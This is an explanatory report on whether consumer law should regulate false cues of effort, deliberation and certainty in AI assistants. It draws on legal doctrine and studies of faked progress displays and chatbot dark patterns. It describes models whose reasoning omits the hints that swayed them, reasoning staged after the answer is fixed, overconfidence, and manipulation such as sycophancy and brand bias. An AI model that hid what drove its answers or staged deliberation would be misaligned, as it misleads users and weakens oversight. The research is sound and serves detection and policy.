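# Should regulation cover deceptive interface cues in AI assistants?

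## What are false cues of effort, deliberation and certainty?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are consumer products that answer questions or carry out tasks through conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. People now ask assistants for advice on health, money and shopping, but they have almost no way of watching the system work. They see the answer and small signs of how it came about, such as a spinning icon, a line that reads "Searching the web", a grey passage headed "Thinking", or a phrase like "I'm quite sure".

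A cue is anything an assistant shows or says that leads a user to infer how it produced an answer or how reliable that answer is. Many cues are accurate, but false ones describe work that never took place or a level of confidence that nothing supports. A user who believes them may buy the wrong thing or keep paying for a service that does less than it seems to. Consumer law has dealt with false advertising for about a century and with manipulative websites for perhaps fifteen years. It is much less settled whether it covers false cues inside a conversation, and whether it should.

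### Three kinds of cue

An effort cue is a sign that the system is doing work, such as a progress bar, a pause or the words "checking 200 sources". The best-documented everyday example comes from TurboTax, an online tax-preparation program, and predates today's assistants. *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*, a 2017 Atlantic article by Kaveh Waddell, describes an animated tax form that lit up line by line while the page displayed a promise to "look over every detail" of his return. Waddell and a colleague read the site's source code and found that the animation was fixed. It ran for the same length of time for every customer and did not appear to contact TurboTax's servers once it had started. A spokesperson for Intuit, which owns TurboTax, said such touches gave customers peace of mind that their returns were accurate.

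Waddell pointed to a 2011 paper that may explain why a company would slow down its own product. In it, two Harvard professors named the "labor illusion", in which people can prefer a longer wait to an instant result when a website signals that it is working, even if the two results are identical.

A deliberation cue is a sign that the system is weighing options. For example, when someone asks an assistant whether to repair or replace a washing machine, the screen might read "Thinking", then "Considering the age of the machine". The cue is often a reasoning display, which is text or a summary that the assistant shows as its thinking before or beside an answer. Companies produce these displays in several ways, some closer to the model's actual processing than others. Deliberation cues can also suggest effort. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots with visible thinking, participants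 commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort. Users of an emotionally supportive chatbot described it as pausing to think about them, while users of an expert-style chatbot took the wait as work towards a better suggestion and described more trust in it. Because these are self-reports, they are good evidence that people make these inferences but weaker evidence of what they go on to do.

Companies also sell deliberation. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), an analysis of AI interfaces, reports that the assistant Grok had a "Think" button, which advertised a reasoning model for the hardest problems in mathematics, science and coding.

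A certainty cue is any wording, tone or number that indicates how likely an answer is to be right, such as "Yes, the museum is definitely open on Mondays" or "90% confident". The standard for judging such cues is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70 of every 100 such days. An assistant that says it is "90% confident" but is right half the time is badly calibrated.

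Users can sometimes spot a false cue of certainty. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily flagged an overconfident tone but often saw politeness, flattery and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour. However, they could compare the two replies, which someone who sees only one answer cannot do.

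### True, decorative and false cues

A cue is true when its natural meaning to a user matches what the system did or how reliable it is, and false when it doesn't. For example, "Searching 12 sites" is true if the system searched 12 sites. A decorative cue implies nothing specific about either. A pulsing dot, for instance, indicates that the user should wait, but users don't base decisions on it, such as which insurer to choose.

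The edge of the decorative category is blurry. The design firm Cloud Four's *Truth Lies and Progress Bars* (2025) recounts how a team built a bar that filled by a set amount, then by a fraction of that, then by a fraction of that again. If the first step fills half the bar and each later step covers half of what remains, the bar creeps towards full and never gets there. When the real operation finished, the bar jumped to 100%. The operation was real and so was its end; the team had invented only the pace, because the true pace was hard to predict and users might worry without some sign of progress. That looks decorative, or close to it. The TurboTax animation is harder to excuse, because it told customers that a check was happening then and there. (Waddell did not show that TurboTax never checked the returns. It may have done so along the way.)

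A certainty cue can also be partly false and partly accurate. On the night of the 2016 US election, The New York Times ran a forecast dial with a jittering needle. Readers who examined the code were furious to find that the movement was random. Gregor Aisch, one of the dial's designers, replied that the needle moved only within the forecast's margin of error, so the jitter conveyed real uncertainty.

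Some researchers defend limited deception. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) uses the term "benevolent deception" for deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Adar later gave Waddell three rules for it: designers should prefer an honest solution where there is one, the deception should measurably improve the product, and the user, if asked, should prefer the deceptive version. The last rule matters most. Many people would choose a smooth progress bar over a stuttering one, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing a fake comparison of insurance policies over a real one.

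Users cannot tell true cues from false ones by looking. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* criticises the typing animation, in which words appear one after another, on the ground that the system has finished the answer before the animation starts. This is not true of every assistant, because language models generate text piece by piece and many assistants display each piece as it arrives. But when an assistant does replay a finished answer, the screen looks the same. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that the social cues that help users also deceive them, which makes it hard to draw a line between assistance and deception. This is a reasonable point about warmth and tone, but it is weaker for a message like "checking 200 sources", because the company's own records would normally show whether the system checked them.

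### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. The term comes from the designer Harry Brignull. In a blog post titled *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) asked other designers for examples of tricks in otherwise respectable products, and his own first example was a low-cost airline slipping insurance into a customer's basket. He started a website to collect more. The project is now called Deceptive Patterns, and Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern". According to Deceptive Patterns, legislation in the EU and California has since taken up ideas first documented on the site. Researchers have compiled long catalogues of these designs, some of them specific to chatbots.

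Usage has shifted on whether a dark pattern must be intentional. Brignull's post described designs carefully crafted using a knowledge of psychology. In *A primer on design industry terminology*, a chapter of his later book, he allowed that some are "profitable accidents". For example, a careless writer leaves subscription charges unclear, revenue jumps, and the business comes to depend on it without knowing why. *Recital 67* of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers practices that distort users' choices "either on purpose or in effect". This broader definition is appealing for AI because a chatbot's dark patterns may emerge from the system's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive, as Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) note in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. Because legal definitions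 are narrower than the ones designers use, as they also warn, a cue can be called a dark pattern without being unlawful.

### Deception, unfairness and disclosure

A law against deception is concerned with whether a company misled people. In the United States the main one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces it, explained its approach in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Under that statement, the FTC (1983) looks for:

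- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- materiality, meaning that the claim is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

The agency does not have to find anyone who was in fact deceived.

A law against unfairness is concerned with harm. The U.S. Code (2018) lets the FTC call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company can meet that test without stating anything false, for instance by making a subscription nearly impossible to cancel. A company can also tell a falsehood that injures nobody much, and fall outside it. (European law uses the word differently. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats misleading consumers as one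 way of being unfair.)

A disclosure rule requires a company to state a particular fact, even if leaving it out would not have deceived anyone. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026 and not yet law, includes both a ban on deception and a disclosure rule. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and Article 11(1) would require influencers to label every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Checking for a label is much easier than proving deception, but a label may do little good. The FTC's statement warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may fail to correct a misleading message.

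### The travel-insurance example

An invented case shows how these laws apply to the same facts. A user asks an assistant which travel insurance to buy. For 20 seconds the screen shows "Comparing 214 policies" and "Weighing your needs". The assistant then recommends policy A and says it is "97% sure" this is the best choice. In fact the system took under a second to fetch a single answer that an insurer had paid for. It compared no policies, and no calculation produced the 97%.

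The display contains all three kinds of cue. "Comparing 214 policies" is an effort cue, and the 20-second wait makes it more believable. "Weighing your needs" is a deliberation cue. It is vaguer, but a user would still assume that something about their trip had affected the result. "97% sure" is a certainty cue.

The hidden sponsorship is a separate issue because the company failed to disclose who paid. Consumer law has long dealt with disguised advertising, and an FTC policy statement on it, printed in the Federal Register (2016), restates the same deception test. A lawyer might well win on the sponsorship without having to address the cues. To learn from this example whether the law covers false cues, we should therefore also ask what would remain of the case if the company had marked the answer "sponsored".

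Three variants change the facts.

| | Effort and deliberation cues | Policy A | The "97% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Faked by the company | A poor choice | Scripted by the company |
| Variant 2 | Faked by the company | Really the best choice | Scripted by the company |
| Variant 3 | True: the system compared 214 policies | Quality left open | Written by the model, unprompted |

Variant 1 supports the strongest legal case because the statements are false, the company planned them, and a customer ended up with bad cover. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and "Comparing 214 policies" is an express claim. The company might still argue that "Weighing your needs" is puffery, an obvious exaggeration that the FTC generally leaves alone because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. It might also call the 97% an opinion, but the FTC would answer that an opinion is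 actionable if it misrepresents its own basis.

In variant 2 the customer ends up with the right policy, so a lawyer would have to explain what the harm was. According to the FTC, consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. A customer who knew that the system had compared nothing might have shopped around, then returned to policy A or chosen something worse. The unfairness test seems even harder to meet because it requires substantial injury. But the display may also influence whether the customer buys the assistant itself. Twenty seconds of apparent work may persuade someone that a monthly subscription is worth the money, much as Waddell suspected that TurboTax's animations made customers a little more willing to pay at the end. Policy A was also the best choice only by luck, so the same display may lead the next customer to a bad policy.

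Variant 3 removes the plan. The comparison took place, the progress messages were accurate, and the only suspect item is a number that nobody at the company wrote, asked for or approved. This raises the legal question of whether the number is the company's statement at all. Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues spread the blame for manipulative replies among companies and developers, the model and users, but a regulator can realistically pursue only the company. The FTC's test depends on what is likely to mislead, and intent matters mainly as evidence that a claim was material. A company's knowledge can still matter because some civil penalties under the statute depend on it. A company that has seen its model generate percentages for a year is in a different position from one that has just launched.

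The number in variant 3 may also be hard to prove false. Policy A turning out to be a bad choice would not alone refute "97% sure", because a perfectly calibrated assistant would be wrong 3 times in 100 at that confidence level. An investigator would need many such recommendations and an agreed way to decide which policy was best for each customer.

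## How do AI assistants produce these cues, and when are they false?

An assistant's interface combines the output of several programs. The language model writes the answer, and sometimes the progress messages and the stated confidence. A second model may summarise the first one's reasoning, and the app adds icons, labels and animations. An investigator has to know which program produced a cue and what triggered it to judge whether the cue is true.

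### Streaming, animations and delays

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An app can stream the tokens, putting each one on the screen as it arrives, or wait for the complete answer. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* gives sample code for both. An app that waits can still show the finished answer with a typing animation.

A typing effect is accurate if the words appear at about the pace the model produces them. Someone with technical skills can check this by watching the data that reaches the browser, because a real stream arrives in many small pieces rather than all at once. The check fails if the company's servers hold back a finished answer and release it slowly, which someone could detect only from the company's own logs.

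Added delays are just as hard to detect. A pause is genuine if the system is still working, and genuine pauses are common. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes a pause of several seconds before some progress messages as normal. An outsider who timed that pause could not tell whether a designer had added it.

Some waiting cues are only decorative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in September that some users would see animated dots and a Snake game while ChatGPT generates an image.

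### Status lines

A line such as "Searching the web" may appear because the model has made a tool call, which is a request to run another program, like a search engine or a file editor. The model may also write the line itself, or a designer may script it to appear after a set number of seconds, whatever the system is doing, as in the TurboTax animation.

When a tool call triggers a status line, the line is almost certain to be true if its wording matches what the tool did. "Checking 200 sources" could mean that a search returned 200 results, that the system opened 200 pages, or that the model processed the text of all 200. Most users would probably assume the last. The company can check which of these happened, and users can check part of it if the assistant lists its sources.

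Lines that the model writes are less reliable. Some Claude models produce short progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's sample, the model writes that it has confirmed a fault in some login code, adds "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call", and then requests a file edit. A developer can check the line about editing against the request. The claim to have confirmed a fault is harder to check, because a log of tool calls shows which files the model opened but not whether it diagnosed the problem correctly.

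Other messages come before any work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the Thinking mode may show a short preamble before reasoning starts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, suggests preambles for apps where delay is a problem, because users see text sooner. A preamble such as "I'll compare the main policies" is therefore a promise, which is false if no comparison follows. The company could check preambles against the tool calls that follow them.

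### Hidden reasoning and its summaries

Many assistants use reasoning models, which generate working text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold this text from developers and offer a summary instead. Anthropic is the most explicit, saying that developers receive "never the raw chain of thought". It uses a different model to write the summary, and its newer Claude models return no thinking text by default, though developers still pay for every hidden token.

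A sample in OpenAI's guide shows how much personality a reasoning summary can add. The model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" in one plain sentence. The summary describes weighing whether to add a hint of Paris's charm, given its history, art and culture, before deciding to be brief. This may be a fair account of the hidden text, but a user who saw it would imagine someone considering how to answer a question that needs no consideration.

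A good summary keeps the main points of the reasoning and adds nothing. Only the company can check whether a summary does this, because only the company can read both the summary and the full reasoning. Anthropic sends developers the full reasoning, but in encrypted form, and several Claude models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer when asked. The company says that summarising prevents misuse, which is a legitimate aim, but it also keeps independent auditors from checking the summaries.

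Sometimes an app has no reasoning summary to show. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained of receiving empty reasoning events but noted that an app could still use them to show that the model is "thinking". A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, said missing summaries are expected in some cases, particularly when the model has tools available. A bare "Thinking" label based on these events accurately shows that the model is generating reasoning text. The display would be false if a developer replaced the missing summary with invented phrases like "Weighing your options".

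### Time labels and thinking levels

Users can check a label such as "Thought for 14 seconds" by timing the wait, but the time is an unreliable measure of how much the model reasoned. It may include time in a queue or time spent waiting for a slow website, and a faster computer does the same work in less time. The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google report to developers with each response, is a better measure of the amount of reasoning, though it doesn't measure quality. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model generated were reasoning tokens.

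Users can also choose a thinking level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, and the higher levels require more expensive plans. The setting limits or influences how much a model reasons rather than fixing the amount, because the models also adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. Claude may skip reasoning altogether on a simple request.

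The model that answers may also differ from the one the user chose. When subscribers on ChatGPT's $200 plan reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. The switch is reasonable as long as the screen makes it clear, but a label that still read "Pro" would be a false cue about something the customer had paid for. OpenAI could check its records to see which model produced each answer, but most users could not tell from the answer alone.

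OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that higher effort "should feel like" the model is taking extra time for a fuller answer, not like a switch to a model with a different style. The passage is mainly about keeping a consistent tone, and the extra processing is real, but the passage also shows that OpenAI designs the impression of effort as well as the processing behind it.

### Does the displayed reasoning match what produced the answer?

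Even an uncut chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the result. They often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic researchers used this design in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young then ran a larger version on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier response,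 and a third to a stolen answer key.

Across 35,856 runs that included a planted hint, models switched to the answer it suggested 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

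These rates depend on the method used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for counting an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Grading the same responses a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so it would be a mistake to quote any one number as the honesty rate of AI reasoning. Both studies found frequent omissions, however.

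Another of Young's results may matter more to consumers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Keyword searches are too crude to support Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the information, but someone who sees only the answer will usually learn nothing about the hint. In the travel-insurance example, a hidden instruction to favour policy A could work the same way. None of these tests covered the summaries of reasoning that ChatGPT or Claude users might see, which could omit even more.

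The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary yes-or-no questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model reasoning its way to the same answer for two opposite questions. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

A separate problem is reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways. They trained small programs, called probes, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer at once. Finally, they used another model to classify whether the text so far had reached an answer. If the first two methods reveal the answer long before the text does, the remaining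 reasoning only looks like deliberation.

The researchers scored the mismatch between a model's internal progress and its visible progress, where a score near zero means that the two advance together. The mismatch was larger on the easier test. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.012, which suggests genuine reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its reasoning on the harder test was less clearly genuine. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

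A model that writes 500 more tokens after its answer is settled is still doing work, so a label saying "Working" is true, but a display suggesting that it is still choosing between options is false. Some reasoning text does reflect real deliberation. Passages where a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large internal shifts. Checking any of this requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders have for open models but not for the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

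### Stated confidence

Outsiders can test certainty cues more easily, because they can ask many questions with known answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, says it is "90% sure" of each, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers group answers with similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The result is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0.20 in this example.

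Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25

By this measure, the assistant's confident numbers were no more useful than saying "50% sure" each time, which would also have scored 0.25. Saying "70% sure" each time would have earned a better score of 0.21.

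Recent models' estimates of their own success can be badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%, with a Brier score of 0.351. Open conjectures are an extreme test, and selecting the ones with the highest estimates would tend to exaggerate overconfidence.

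Question answering is closer to what consumers do. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. That is about nine errors in every 50 answers, when its stated confidence implied one. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Better models do not reliably match their stated confidence to their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. More reasoning effort generally helped, and two models beat the study's human tester. Weak models can be far more overconfident. On a hard ten-option test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got only 16% to 29% of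 questions right stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

These studies asked models to give their confidence as a number. In ordinary use, an assistant more often conveys certainty through its wording, and "definitely" has no agreed percentage. An investigator could still measure how often the assistant's answers are right when they contain "definitely" and compare that with answers that contain "probably".

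One source of overconfidence is the way models learn to express certainty. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, points out that a model's stated confidence is simply more generated text. The model has learned how people talk when they are sure, not how often such people are right. The paper argues for a different kind of model, but current ones may already contain useful information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. If this works in commercial systems, companies can correct false certainty in a way that users can't.

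Training on human preferences can add to the problem. People compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure, even if no one intended it. Shi and colleagues describe how rewarding confident, fluent delivery can encourage false statements made with unwarranted certainty. This mechanism is plausible, but they draw it from earlier research and did not measure how much overconfidence the training causes.

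An AI assistant's tone alone is little evidence of whether its confidence is justified. To illustrate its August 2026 update, OpenAI compared two replies to someone asking whether they could cycle to the beach without getting soaked. The older model began "Probably yes" and the newer one began "Yes". OpenAI preferred the newer reply because it was more direct and left out needless detail. The company also reported that, on prompts about finance, medicine and law, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new model than with the old one. The firmer tone may therefore be justified, but confirming this would require data on how often answers that begin with a flat "Yes" are correct.

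### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure dark patterns in language models, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged the replies, and human experts reviewed the sample. On average, the judges found the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. On brand bias, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' replies as less deceptive than the other two judges did.

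| Category | Average rate | What the test looks for | Bearing on cues of effort, deliberation or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 79% | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | Partial: the user takes the result for a faithful version |
| User retention | 77% | Fostering a false sense of friendship | None directly |
| Harmful generation | 55% | Producing dangerous or misleading content | None |
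| Anthropomorphization | 35% | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | Partial: it can imply human-like deliberation |
| Brand bias | 29% | Favouring the developer's own products | None: it concerns what the assistant recommends |
| Sycophancy | 13% | Reinforcing the user's views at the cost of honesty | Partial: it can make a doubtful claim sound certain |

DarkBench's 48% figure doesn't show how common false cues are, because none of the benchmark's categories tests progress messages, reasoning displays or calibration. It doesn't show how common everyday manipulation is either, because the prompts were adversarial. Later writers sometimes omit that qualification. For example, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites DarkBench's finding of such behaviour in roughly half of conversations as a sign that it is common. The models tested are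 also old by current standards, and the newest dates from 2024.

Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The pattern in the outputs is consistent with deliberate design but could equally come from the training data, and the researchers had no access to the private instructions that companies give their chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues are more careful and leave intent open.

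DarkBench, the reasoning studies by Young and by Boppana and colleagues, and the product documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report no case of a major assistant deliberately faking effort. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because a company would have little reason to publish such a feature and the studies examined what models write, not what apps add around it. A regulator could check directly by comparing when answers were ready with when users saw them.

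## Do the cues change what people believe and choose?

A cue can change how people rate an assistant (for example, how thoughtful or trustworthy they find it), whether they accept its answers, and what they buy or whether they keep using the product. Consumer law concerns choices and conduct, so for a regulator an accepted answer is stronger evidence than a higher questionnaire score, and a purchase is usually stronger evidence than an accepted answer.

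### Effort

Waddell explained TurboTax's animations with the labor illusion, an idea that comes from five experiments on travel and dating websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built mock websites that displayed searches but returned prepared results. The searches never took place, so the displays were false effort cues.

In the first experiment, 266 people looked for the same flight. Some received results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of airline sites and fares. Everyone got the same flights. People who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew, but the list raised them at every wait time.

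The second experiment came closer to a market choice. Each of 118 people used two rival sites that offered the same service, one instantly and one slowly, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. These are stated preferences, since nobody was spending money on a flight.

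Seeing the work seems to have mattered more than the amount of it. In the third experiment, some participants read that the site would search 100 sites, waited 30 seconds, and afterwards guessed that it had searched about 53. Participants who watched the changing display guessed only 28 but rated the service higher, at 5.13 against 4.49. Buell and Norton's analysis suggests that people feel grateful when they see effort, and that this gratitude raises their opinion of the service. The moving display in the travel-insurance example might therefore persuade people more than the number 214 does, although the number is easier to prove false.

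A fourth experiment, with 116 people, varied the stated amount of work by having the site list either 3 or 36 sources. The number of sources made no significant difference overall, though the display had a clear benefit only with 36. The display also raised participants' predictions of their future use of the service by about one point on a seven-point scale. This is the most relevant result for subscriptions, but people often misjudge what they will do over the next year.

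The illusion can also backfire. In the fifth experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that presented a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. Among those shown an unattractive match, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who got the result instantly. A company cannot easily use a show of effort to cover for visibly poor results. But this offers users of AI assistants little protection, because they often cannot tell a poor answer from a good one. A bad insurance policy, for example, may look fine until the customer makes a claim.

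Companies can benefit from showing customers real effort. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay studied food service and found that letting customers and staff see each other contributed to a 17.3% rise in customer-reported quality. Service also became faster, so part of the reported improvement was probably real.

The most direct evidence on chatbot delays comes from *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 240 American adults used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for three writing or advice tasks. The server held back each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. The screen showed a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label, so any effect came from the wait itself.

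People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did, but the 20-second wait brought no significant gain in usefulness. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others wondered whether their internet connection had failed, especially after the longest waits.

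Trust ratings and behaviour did not change significantly with the delay. People sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text however long they waited. This is weak evidence that delay has no effect on behaviour, because the participants were being paid to finish and had no rival assistant to switch to. The study does show that a pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful without making people trust it more. Tan and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade as people get used to faster models.

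Adding a label to the pause may not change behaviour either. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in an AI adviser had fallen below 5 out of 10 saw "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before its next recommendation. The researchers hoped this would stop people from rejecting good advice, but it did not improve their reliance on the adviser or the accuracy of their decisions. Forced pauses when trust was high did improve both. An artificial delay can therefore help users if it gives them time to consider the advice.

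### Deliberation

Showing people an AI's reasoning has a small but measurable effect on their decisions. In a preregistered study, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation, and earned a small sum for every correct decision. One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", and the other two saw a short or a long version of the AI's reasoning.

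For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only scores for education and experience. Participants agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time in the spinner group and 90.7% in the group that saw the long reasoning. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality score, which strongly affected the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Agreement fell in every group, but less where people could read the reasoning. It was 77.3% with the spinner, 81.3% with short reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

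A rise of four percentage points means about one more agreement in every 25 decisions. The long reasoning also made the personality score less useful: the score improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the spinner group but by only 15.0 points in the group that saw the reasoning. The reasoning led some people to give too little weight to information they had and the AI did not. This could easily happen with an assistant, because a traveller asking about insurance may know things about their health or plans that they never typed in.

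The experiment's design limits what it can prove about false cues. The comparison group also saw a deliberation cue, the "AI is thinking" spinner, so the four points measure only the effect of adding reasoning text. The spinner and text together could have a larger effect. The text was edited from real reasoning by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the experiment did not test invented deliberation.

It also did not separate right answers from wrong ones in its main measure of agreement. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made that distinction in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly, and few could solve the questions themselves.

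| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so these figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning makes people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The claim fits the one-sided argument better, but even that raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points. The main text reports no significance tests, and with groups this small, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Summaries, which most users of commercial assistants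 see, had a modest, harmless effect.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. But a different model had written those arguments after the answer existed, so they could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. People seem to prefer a tidy account to the actual reasoning text, which is itself an imperfect record. A company that displayed one of these arguments under the heading "Thinking" would be showing a false deliberation cue, and users would probably find it more convincing than a true one.

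### Certainty

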